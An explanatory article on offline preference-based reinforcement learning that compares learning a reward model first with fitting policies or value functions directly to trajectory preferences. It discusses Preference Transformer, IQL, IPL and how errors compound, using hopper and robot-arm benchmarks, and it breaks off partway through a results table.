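# Learning a Policy Directly from Trajectory Preferences Offline, Compared with Learning a Reward Model First

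## Learning from recorded behaviour and preference labels

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a robot, from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and a person's judgements about which of two recordings is better. The agent does not interact with its environment during training, and nobody has to write a formula that defines success. The usual method first fits a network, the *reward model*, that scores each action in each situation to fit the person's judgements, and then trains the agent to maximise its total score. Since 2023, several research groups have trained the agent without a separate reward model, hoping that removing this network will reduce the errors passed on to the agent.

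### States, rewards and values

One example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling over. At each time step, its controller receives the *state* $s$ (roughly, the position and speed of every joint) and outputs an *action* $a$ (a torque for each joint). The *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives a probability to each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in a run, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory.

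Formally, this is a Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend on the present state and action, not on how the hopper got there.

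The *reward* is a number given for each step. The hopper's standard reward combines forward speed, a bonus for staying up and a penalty for effort. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards over a whole run, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

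Most algorithms get there by way of value functions. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards; a network that estimates it is a *critic*. The difference between them is the *advantage*,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose the hopper is in mid-air and $V$ is 50. If swinging the foot forward has a Q-value of 60, its advantage is 10; if letting the foot trail has a Q-value of 20, its advantage is −30. The Bellman equation ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

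$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Algorithms train a critic by moving the left side of the first equation towards the right side over many recorded steps. Given $Q$ and $V$, one can also solve the equation for $r$, and some of the direct methods depend on that.

### Why a policy that leaves the data fails

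In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions produce data that corrects the critic's errors. If the critic overestimates the value of a violent kick, the policy tries it, the hopper falls, and the fall is added to the data. *Offline reinforcement learning* removes this correction because the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, collected by another policy, and cannot interact with the environment until training ends.

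Unrecorded actions can lead an algorithm to overestimate value. Many algorithms estimate the value of the next state by taking the maximum of $Q(s',a')$ over all possible actions $a'$. The critic is a neural network, so it returns a number for every action, including those far from anything in the data. Some of these estimates are too high, and the maximum selects them. The Bellman update then carries the inflated value back to earlier states. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the result as gross overestimation, with policies that favour actions whose high estimated value is not real. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) note in *D4RL* that strong online algorithms can diverge even on recordings of an expert. Once the hopper has made an unrecorded move, it is likely to land in an unrecorded state, where the policy's next action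 is also a guess.

*Coverage* is how well the recordings include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. *Pessimism* means lowering the estimated value of behaviour that the data covers poorly.

### Behaviour cloning, IQL and the Decision Transformer

The simplest offline method, *behaviour cloning*, does not estimate value. It trains the policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state by maximising $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a\mid s)]$ over the dataset. It needs no reward, but it copies clumsy hops along with good ones. Small errors also compound, because each one moves the hopper further from the states the policy has learned to handle.

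Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, is the algorithm that most two-stage experiments use for their second stage. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed it so that training never evaluates an unrecorded action. It fits $V$ with a lopsided squared error,

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

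With $\tau = 0.7$, the value in the example code of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recorded action that beats $V$ pulls with weight 0.7 and one that falls short pulls with weight 0.3. $V$ therefore settles near the value of the better recorded actions, which stands in for the dangerous maximum. The critic then learns by ordinary squared error towards $r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$. Last comes the policy, which maximises

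$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

This is behaviour cloning in which actions with higher advantage get more weight. At $\beta = 0$ it is plain cloning. Extracting the policy does not affect $V$ or $Q$, so it can happen during or after the critic's training.

The *Decision Transformer* of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions and the *return-to-go*, the sum of rewards still to come in that recording, and it has no critic. At test time the user sets a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward received from that target. On one mixed-quality hopper dataset it scored 82.7, against 27.6 for behaviour cloning, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. Much of the gain may come from separating good recordings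 from bad, because Chen and colleagues also found that cloning only the highest-return part of the data could match or beat other offline methods when data was plentiful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later simplified the design in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*. They showed that only the latest return-to-go matters for the prediction, and got better results by leaving out the earlier ones.

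Such methods struggle with *stitching*. If one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, a good learner should be able to get from A to C. A critic makes this possible by propagating the value of C back through B to A. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods without this repeated backward propagation did very poorly on datasets that require stitching. The Decision Transformer also needs rewards to compute its return-to-go. Preference labels don't include rewards, so a direct method built on it has to condition the policy on something else.

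### What the annotator supplies

Offline preference learning uses two datasets. One is large and unlabelled, and contains steps $(s,a,s')$ without rewards. The other is small and contains triples $(\sigma^0,\sigma^1,y)$, where $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ are segments and $y$ is the *preference label*, which is 1 if the annotator preferred $\sigma^1$, 0 if they preferred $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie.

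In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected the preference labels that many later papers reuse. They drew random pairs of 100-step segments from standard datasets and watched them as three-second clips. For the hopper, they labelled 500 pairs from one dataset and 100 from another. The second dataset has about two million steps, so the 100 labelled pairs cover at most 20,000 of them, or about one percent. The researchers did the labelling themselves, following a written instruction to prefer the hopper that gets further to the right with little energy, but to mark it down if it lands unsteadily, even when it has travelled further.

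Turning such labels into a training signal takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone starts from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Give each segment a score, the sum of its rewards. The probability that the annotator prefers $\sigma^1$ is then

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t r(s^0_t,a^0_t)},$$

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give 50%. A lead of 2 gives about 88%. To fit a reward model $r_\psi$, the usual method minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels:

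$$L(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^0,\sigma^1,y)}\big[\,y\log P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0] + (1-y)\log P[\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1]\,\big].$$

If the model assigns a probability of 88% to the segment that the annotator chose, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If the annotator chose the other segment, the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce this loss.

A label covers 100 steps and does not identify the hop that decided it. The labels also don't determine the level of the rewards. As Hejna and Sadigh point out in *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no predicted preference between segments of equal length. It does change the Q-function. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an extra 1 per step raises every Q-value by as much as 100. The formula's assumption that people judge a segment by its summed reward is also open to dispute, and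 some direct methods assume instead that people judge it by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available.

### Scripted labels, benchmarks and scores

Human labels are slow to collect, so many experiments use a *scripted teacher*, a program that adds up the benchmark's own hidden reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. Its labels are consistent, but they miss things that people notice at once. In one maze task, Kim and colleagues show a scripted teacher picking the four-legged robot that is nearer the goal, even though it is lying on its back, while the human annotator picked the other. They found high rates of disagreement between scripted and human labels on every task they checked. Scripted labels are therefore an easier and somewhat different test of a method than human labels.

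Most of the published comparisons use D4RL, the benchmark of Fu and colleagues. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for testing the finished policy. For the hopper, three datasets matter:

- *medium*: a million steps from a policy whose training stopped early, at about a third of expert performance;
- *medium-replay*: everything that policy's training run recorded on the way there, early falls included;
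- *medium-expert*: half expert behaviour, half the weaker kind.

D4RL also has a two-legged walker and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and stitching is essential. To compare tasks, researchers convert the average return into a *normalised score*:

$$100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}.$$

For the half-cheetah, a running robot, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of about −280 and an expert return of 12,135, so a policy that averages 5,927, halfway between them, scores 50. Scores can pass 100; on one walker dataset several methods reach 110. The return is computed from the benchmark's hidden reward even when people supplied the labels, so a policy that did what the annotators wanted would lose points where that differed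 from the built-in reward. Another problem is that on many D4RL datasets offline algorithms do about as well with every reward set to zero, as Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

In MetaWorld, the other common benchmark, a simulated robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers and assembles parts, and researchers usually report the percentage of attempts that succeed. Its preference labels are mostly scripted and more plentiful. Hejna and Sadigh used between 500 and 4,000 per task.

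### No reward model, or no second phase

The method began online, with people labelling behaviour while the agent was still learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long. With 700 human labels per task, they came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robots. With 900 labels, in under an hour, they taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. Collecting all the labels at the start worked badly. In the video game Pong, one agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

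In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) avoided trial and error because it is slow and can be dangerous on a real robot. They showed an annotator recorded segments of behaviour, fitted a reward model to the annotator's preferences, froze it, and then used it to train a policy with offline reinforcement learning. This is the *two-stage method*. From recordings of a point robot moving between random places, their system learned to circle a maze counter-clockwise, although none of the recordings was made to demonstrate this.

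Papers that try to improve on it tend to treat two separate claims as one. A *direct method* has no separate reward model. A *single-phase method* fits the preferences and trains the policy in the same training loop. Neither implies the other. The 2017 system had a separate reward model but updated it alongside the policy throughout training. Hejna and Sadigh use no reward model and fit a Q-function straight to the labels. They describe this as combining the two phases, but their algorithm extracts the policy only once the Q-function is finished, so under the strict definition it is direct but not single-phase. The order makes little difference in their case, since the policy does not feed back into the Q-function. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) drops the reward model and alternates between fitting preferences and training the policy, so its method is both direct and single-phase.

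Some methods don't fit neatly into either category. *PAWS* (2026) first trains an advantage function on the labels and then uses it to train a policy. The advantage function is not a reward model, but it still scores every state and action, and its errors can still affect the policy. If a paper credits a gain to "removing the reward model" but its experiment also removed the second training phase, readers cannot tell from the scores alone which change caused the gain.

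## The two-stage method and how its errors compound

In the two-stage method, the frozen reward model gives every step of the large unlabelled dataset a reward, and an offline algorithm, usually IQL, trains on those rewards as if they were true. For the hopper's medium-expert dataset, 100 labels produce about two million rewards, and later training never checks those rewards against the annotator's judgement.

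### Preference Transformer

Preference Transformer, the system that Kim and colleagues built, is the two-stage baseline in several papers on direct methods. An ordinary reward model takes only the present state and action as input, and scores a segment by adding up its rewards. Kim and colleagues doubted both assumptions. What happened a second ago can change how a person judges the present moment, and people weigh some moments far more heavily than others. Their model therefore predicts

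$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\frac{\exp\sum_t w^1_t\,\hat r^1_t}{\exp\sum_t w^1_t\,\hat r^1_t+\exp\sum_t w^0_t\,\hat r^0_t}.$$

Here the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on every step of the segment up to $t$, and the importance weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment.

A small transformer turns each step into a vector, using only that step and the ones before it. A final attention layer maps each vector to a reward and computes, for each step, a set of weights over all the steps in the segment. Averaging those sets gives the final weights $w_t$, which add up to 1, so a segment's score is a weighted average of its rewards. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss and takes under ten minutes with 1,000 labels, while IQL takes about an hour.

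Some goals require a reward model that remembers earlier steps. A double backflip is hard to reward one step at a time because the hopper's current state doesn't show how many times it has rotated since take-off. Kim and colleagues taught the hopper this trick with 300 human comparisons, collected while the agent trained online. An agent with a step-by-step reward failed to learn it. In a maze task, the learned weights peaked when the four-legged robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

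To relabel the large dataset, the researchers feed the network the 100 steps ending at step $t$, keep $\hat r_t$ as that step's reward, and discard the weight $w_t$. IQL therefore maximises a discounted sum of the rewards without these weights, even though the network fitted the rewards as parts of a weighted average. If the network represented the importance of a fall mainly through a large weight, the policy is trained without that information.

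Another mismatch is that IQL's critic and policy take only the current state as input, while the reward depends on the last 100 steps. The same state can therefore have different rewards, and the critic can only average them. Hejna and Sadigh call this combination theoretically inconsistent. Kim and colleagues tried adding the previous predicted reward to the state, but average scores fell from 83.7 to 76.9 on the hopper and walker and from 49.4 to 37.8 in the mazes. They attribute the drop to IQL's settings, which its designers had tuned for rewards that don't depend on past steps.

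In their main experiment, they ran IQL with three kinds of reward model trained on human labels, and also with the benchmark's true reward. Each figure below is an average over four datasets, with eight runs on each. The robot-arm figures are success rates. The LSTM is an older kind of network with memory.

| Tasks | True reward | Step-by-step model | LSTM model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
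| AntMaze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and walker | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

On the hopper and walker, Preference Transformer nearly matched the true reward. But in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) found a larger gap when they ran the released code on the same four datasets, with fewer labels on one. Their scores average about 70 for Preference Transformer and 92 for the true reward. Hejna and Sadigh got much higher scores from the step-by-step model, 103 instead of 58 on hopper medium-expert and 70 instead of 12 on medium-replay. They credit careful tuning and training on random 64-step pieces of the segments. Bad tuning of the reward model probably explains some of the gap between learned and true rewards in these tables.

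### Where the errors enter

Labels are scarce. Hejna and Sadigh trained the two-stage method with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 scripted labels per MetaWorld task. The success rate for opening a drawer rose from 66% to 87%, 90% and 95%. For sliding a plate, it was 55%, 57%, 24% and 55%, perhaps because some random draws of comparisons are easier to learn from. The policy trained only on the labelled segments, so extra labels also gave it more behaviour to learn from, and better rewards can't explain all of the improvement on the drawer task. An and colleagues varied only the number of labels on hopper medium-replay. With 200 labels, Preference Transformer followed by IQL produced a hopper that stood still.

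More labels don't help if the formula misdescribes how people choose. Scripted labels offer a rough test because the scripted teacher adds up step rewards, as the formula assumes. With a step-by-step reward model, Kim and colleagues got an average of 79.6 on the hopper and walker from scripted labels and 62.4 from human ones. That drop would be expected if people judge clips in some other way. It could also arise because the scripted labels come from the same reward that the benchmark uses for scoring, while the human annotators followed instructions about steady landings. But Preference Transformer scored 80.1 with scripted labels and 83.7 with human ones, so the annotators' different goals do not seem to have lowered scores much. The results are noisy, though. On hopper medium-expert, Preference Transformer scored 39 with scripted labels and 69 with human ones, with a standard deviation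 of about 30 in each case.

Even a correct formula does not determine the reward of each step, because a label constrains only the segment's total. Suppose the hopper moves forward for one step, with a true reward of 1, and then stands for one step, with a true reward of 0. A reward model that gives 0 to moving and 1 to standing produces the same total, so it fits every label on that segment equally well. But a policy can repeat one of the steps, and under the learned rewards the best plan is to stand forever, which has a predicted return of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and a true return of 0. Only comparisons between segments with different proportions of moving and standing can reveal the mistake.

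This may be part of why training on 64-step pieces improved Hejna and Sadigh's hopper results so much. Each piece gets the label of the full segment, so the labels constrain many overlapping totals instead of one. Using pieces also produces more training examples from a small set of labels, so the result doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

The second stage then favours actions whose estimated rewards are too high. If ten actions have equal true value and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.15 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. With a hundred actions, it is too high by about 0.25. This does no harm when the actions are equally good, but when they differ, the policy can choose a worse action because its reward was overestimated more.

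IQL's lopsided average inflates $V$ less than a true maximum would. At $\tau = 0.7$, and with many recorded actions to average over, the same noise raises $V$ by only about 0.03. But IQL's main safeguard, never evaluating unrecorded actions, doesn't help here, because the wrong rewards are on recorded steps.

The drop in performance from using learned rewards also depends on the algorithm trained on them. An and colleagues used Preference Transformer's rewards to train both IQL and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the critic's values for actions not in the dataset. Across six locomotion datasets, CQL scored slightly higher than IQL with true rewards (85.1 against 82.7) but lower with learned ones (62.2 against 67.8). Switching from true to learned rewards lowered CQL's score by about 23 points and IQL's by about 15.

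The critic adds the errors up over time. Write $\delta(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)$ for the error in the learned reward. For a fixed policy, subtracting the Bellman equation for the true reward from the one for the learned reward gives

$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\delta(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

If the reward is 0.05 too high at every step, the Q-value is 5 too high at $\gamma=0.99$. If each step's error is instead $+0.05$ or $-0.05$ at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical error in the Q-value is only about 0.35. A reward model's errors are likely to be closer to the first case, because the network tends to make similar mistakes in similar states and the hopper passes through similar states on every hop.

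Policy training then magnifies differences in the critic's estimates. IQL copies each recorded action with weight $\exp(\beta(Q-V))$, usually with $\beta=3$ for locomotion. At that setting, if the critic overestimates an action's advantage by 0.5, the action gets about 4.5 times the weight it should. Hejna and Sadigh give this *error cascade*, in which errors pass from reward model to critic to policy, as a main reason for doing without a reward model.

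### How much a reward error can cost

A short derivation bounds the damage. Suppose the learned reward is never off by more than $e$ on any state and action, and planning is exact, so the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ really is the best one under the learned reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward, and write $V$ and $\hat V$ for values under the true and learned rewards. For any fixed policy, the two values differ by at most $e$ now, $\gamma e$ at the next step, $\gamma^2 e$ after that, and so on:

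$$|\hat V^\pi-V^\pi|\;\le\;\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t e\;=\;\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now split the loss into three differences:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}=\big(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The outer two are each at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The middle one is zero or negative, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the learned reward. Hence

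$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.05$, the policy loses at most 10 out of a possible 100. If planning is not exact, the planning error adds to this bound. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this form for its method, with an extra term for errors in a network trained before any labels arrive.

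The worst case can occur in a task with one state and two actions, worth 0.55 and 0.45 per step. A reward model that assigns 0.50 to both is off by only 0.05 for each action. If the planner breaks the tie by always choosing the worse action, it loses 0.1 per step, or 10 over 100 steps.

The bound is often much larger than the actual loss, though. If the learned reward is 0.5 too high everywhere, the formula allows a loss of 100, the largest possible. But in a task that never ends, or always lasts the same number of steps, this shift raises every policy's return equally, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the ranking. A shift can matter for the hopper because its run ends when it falls. A large upward shift makes staying up worth more than moving, while a large downward shift can make the reward for every step negative, so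 that the best policy is to fall at once. The preference labels don't determine the level of the rewards, so it has to be set another way.

The bound can also seem more reassuring than it is, because it uses the *largest* error anywhere, whereas training reduces an average loss over the labelled pairs. Suppose the recorded hopper passes through a crouch once in every 100 steps. The crouch's true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 1 and gets every other reward right. The average error over the recorded steps is then 0.01, and using that as $e$ in the formula would suggest a loss of at most 2. But if the hopper can stay in the crouch, the best policy under the learned reward crouches forever and can lose nearly 100.

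Each 100-step segment contains one crouch, so this mistake adds 1 to both scores in every comparison and cancels. The reward model can therefore fit the labels as well as the true reward does and still lead to a terrible policy. The harm depends on how often the policy visits the places where the reward is wrong, compared with how often those places appear in the recordings. In this example the ratio is 100 to 1.

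### Testing learned rewards directly

Three experiments look at the learned rewards themselves, or change them while leaving the rest of the training alone.

An and colleagues plotted the rewards that a Preference Transformer model predicted for the hopper against the benchmark's true rewards, and concluded that the model fails to capture the underlying structure. They give no correlation, but the plot is good evidence that the model doesn't recover the benchmark's reward. Some scatter is expected, because the predicted reward depends on earlier steps and the true one does not. If the model learned from human labels, as in the paper's main experiments, some of the mismatch may also reflect the annotators' preference for steady landings. A poor match on a D4RL dataset also need not lower the policy's score, because training with zero rewards often does about as well there, so the plot is weak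 evidence that the mismatch does any harm.

Hejna and Sadigh came closer to showing cause and effect by training a step-by-step reward model for different numbers of updates and running IQL on each version. Training too briefly underfitted the model, training too long overfitted it, and the policy got worse in both cases. The model overfitted easily on walker medium-expert, which has 100 human labels. It tended to underfit on walker medium-replay, which has 500, and on drawer opening with 500 scripted labels. Since longer training normally lowers the loss on the training labels, the overfitted models show that a better fit to the labels can come with a worse policy. Finding the right stopping point usually takes a separate set of labels, which is hard to set aside when there are only 100.

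They also argue that the cascade makes results vary more from run to run, but the numbers they reprint from Kim and colleagues don't support that very well. Over eight locomotion and robot-arm datasets, the average standard deviation was 11.0 for IQL with the *true* reward, and 10.2, 13.9 and 9.1 with the three kinds of learned reward. Much of the variation seems to come from IQL, or from the small number of test runs, and would remain even with a perfect reward model.

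Yang and colleagues ran the cleanest of the three tests. Before using any rewards or labels, they trained a network that represents policies for a wide range of goals. A formula then selects the policy that matches the rewards given for a sample of recorded steps. They ran this selection once with true rewards and once with rewards from a Bradley–Terry model, on two tasks in which a simulated walker has to run or flip. Averaged over five seeds, the learned rewards gave substantially lower returns. Compared with the true rewards, the predicted rewards were compressed towards the middle of the range.

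The critic and the policies were finished before the learned rewards were introduced, so the loss must come from errors in the rewards themselves, not from any effect on the critic or the policies. Human inconsistency can't explain it either, because the labels were scripted. Yang and colleagues also avoided D4RL because methods can score well on it even with meaningless rewards. Shrinking every reward towards the middle by the same proportion would have been harmless, so the reward model must also have lost some of the differences between good and bad steps. This might be because the labels constrain only total rewards, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The evidence is also limited to two tasks with the same simulated body.

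### Reward error and dynamics error

A perfect reward model would still leave the policy with incomplete recordings to learn from. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate this problem from the errors in the reward. Their algorithm fits one model to the environment's dynamics and another to the annotator's rewards. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable models that still fit the data, which is a form of pessimism. When the algorithm draws pairs of recorded trajectories at random for labelling, they prove that, with high probability,

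$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\underbrace{H R_{\max}\,C_T\sqrt{\frac{c_T L_T}{N_o}}}_{\text{dynamics}}\;+\;\underbrace{2\kappa\,C_R\sqrt{\frac{c_R L_R}{N_p}}}_{\text{reward}}.$$

$N_o$ is the number of recorded steps and $N_p$ is the number of labels. $H$ is the length of a run and $R_{\max}$ is the largest total reward possible in a run. $C_T$ and $C_R$ measure coverage, and they grow when the data contains little information about what the best policy would do. $L_T$ and $L_R$ are logarithmic terms that depend on how flexible the two models are, and $c_T$ and $c_R$ are constants.

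The two terms add up, and each shrinks with a different kind of data. Going from 100 labels to 400 roughly halves the reward term but leaves the dynamics term unchanged. A million more recorded steps shrink the dynamics term, but they don't reduce the reward term unless someone labels more comparisons. Removing the reward model would not fill gaps in the recordings.

The factor $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $x$ is the difference between two trajectories' total rewards. It is about 9.5 if the totals differ by at most 2, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. When one trajectory is far better than the other, the annotator almost always picks it, so the label carries hardly any information about how much better it is. Close comparisons give the reward model more information about the size of the difference.

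The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model can represent the true reward, which rules out one of the main sources of error. It also doesn't cover IQL, which learns no model of the dynamics. Experiments can separate IQL's errors in a similar way by running it on both the learned and the true rewards. The shortfall with true rewards comes from the recordings and the algorithm, and any further shortfall comes from the learned rewards. In An and colleagues' runs on the four hopper and walker datasets, IQL falls about 8 points short of the expert's 100 with true rewards, and learned rewards add about 22 points to that shortfall.

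## Fitting the value function to preferences: IPL and PVO

In the two-stage method, the preference labels train the reward network, and the critic learns only from that network's output. Hejna and Sadigh's Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) has no reward network. It fits the critic to the labels, which is possible because a critic implies a reward for every step.

### The reward implied by a critic

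Solving the Bellman equation for the reward gives

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Hejna and Sadigh call this rearrangement the *inverse Bellman operator*, and $r_Q$ is the *implicit reward*. Suppose the critic's Q-value for the hopper's push-off is 10 and the value of the next state is 9.5. With $\gamma=0.99$, the implicit reward of the push-off is $10-0.99\times 9.5=0.595$.

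For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, given by $r=(I-\gamma P^\pi)Q$, where $P^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between state–action pairs under the policy. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $I-\gamma P^\pi$ is invertible, so each reward function also corresponds to exactly one Q-function. Because $Q$ already determines $r$, Hejna and Sadigh argue that learning both is unnecessary.

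IPL alternates between two updates. The first changes $Q$ while holding $V$ fixed. It draws a few labelled pairs, sums the implicit rewards $r_Q$ over each segment, and uses these sums in the Bradley–Terry formula in place of a reward model's. The loss is the usual cross-entropy against the labels. If the formula gives a probability of 30% to the segment that the annotator preferred, the update pushes $Q$ up at every step of that segment and down at every step of the other, with a weight of 0.7 at each step. The second update changes $V$, using IQL's asymmetric squared error on both labelled and unlabelled steps. IQL's weighted behaviour cloning then produces the policy.

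Alternating the updates carries value back to earlier steps. Suppose an implicit reward of 0.595 for the push-off fits the labels well, and the second update then raises the value of the next state from 9.5 to 10.5. The implicit reward drops to −0.395, which worsens the fit, so the next update of $Q$ tends to raise the push-off's Q-value towards 10.99. An ordinary critic has the same effect because it moves $Q$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$.

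Other offline algorithms can supply $V$. Hejna and Sadigh also tried XQL, which replaces IQL's lopsided average with a soft maximum over the recorded actions,

$$V(s)=\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the recordings and $\alpha$ sets how closely the learned policy has to stay to it. This version connects IPL to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models. If every segment is a single step and both segments start from the same state, there is no next state to value, and the implicit reward is simply $Q$. XQL's policy then satisfies $Q(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}+Z(s)$. The term $Z(s)$ is the same for both actions and cancels in the comparison, which leaves DPO's loss.

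### Why the loss needs a penalty

The labels don't determine the level of $Q$. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged but moves the Q-values, so the labels provide no gradient to bring $Q$ back down if it drifts upwards.

They don't limit the size of the rewards either. A lead of 2 for the preferred segment gives a loss of about 0.13, and a lead of 4 gives about 0.02. Once the implicit rewards rank every labelled pair correctly, which is easy for a neural network with 100 labels, each doubling of the rewards lowers the loss further.

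Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty on squared implicit rewards:

$$L(Q)=L_{\text{pref}}(Q)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big].$$

Without the penalty, the score on hopper medium-replay falls from 73.6 to 10.4, and the average over eight datasets with human labels falls from 79 to 38. The suspected cause is that the implicit rewards keep growing and the Q-values explode. The exact strength of the penalty seems to matter much less, since results on the drawer-opening task hardly changed over a range of values for $\lambda$.

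The penalty also applies to steps outside the labelled segments, where it may do some harm. These steps make up about 99% of hopper medium-expert, and the update of $Q$ on them contains only the penalty, which pulls the implicit reward towards zero. Preferences affect these steps only as far as the network generalises from the labelled ones. A reward network has to generalise in the same way, but nothing pulls its predictions on unlabelled steps towards zero. Hejna and Sadigh's experiments don't isolate this effect.

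They also prove a convergence theorem. IPL converges to the optimal policy for the reward function

$$r^*=\arg\min_r\; L_{\text{pref}}(r)+\lambda\,\psi(r),$$

where $\psi$ is the penalty, under two conditions. The algorithm that supplies $V$ must be one that finds the optimal policy for a given reward, and the penalised loss must be strictly convex, so that it has a single minimum. The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and a complete fit to the labels at every round. A squared penalty makes the loss strictly convex only if it covers every possible state and action. The experiments use neural networks and penalise only recorded steps, so the theorem does not guarantee that IPL will converge on the hopper.

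The theorem also shows that removing the reward network cannot fix every error, because $r^*$ is the same reward a two-stage method would learn from the same labels with the same penalty. In the ideal case, both methods end with the same policy and the same mistakes from scarce labels or a wrong model of how people choose. Errors also still grow over time, because that growth comes from the Bellman equation. IPL can only remove the practical failures of a separate first stage, such as a reward model that trained for too long.

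*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a similar limit in IQ-Learn, the imitation learning method from which Hejna and Sadigh adapted the inverse Bellman operator. Many reward functions fit the demonstrations equally well, and the penalty selects one of them, but not necessarily the true one.

### Results with human labels

Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight datasets with the human labels that Kim and colleagues collected. Four are hopper and walker datasets, and the other four are recordings of a robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can, operated by either skilled operators or a mixed group. The fairest comparison is with their tuned two-stage baseline, a step-by-step reward model followed by IQL, because it uses the same IQL settings and cuts segments into shorter pieces in the same way. The figures for IPL and this baseline are means and standard deviations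 over five seeds, and those for Preference Transformer come from Kim and colleagues.

| Dataset | IPL | Tuned two-stage baseline | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 73.6 ± 6.7 | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 84.5 ± 4.1 |
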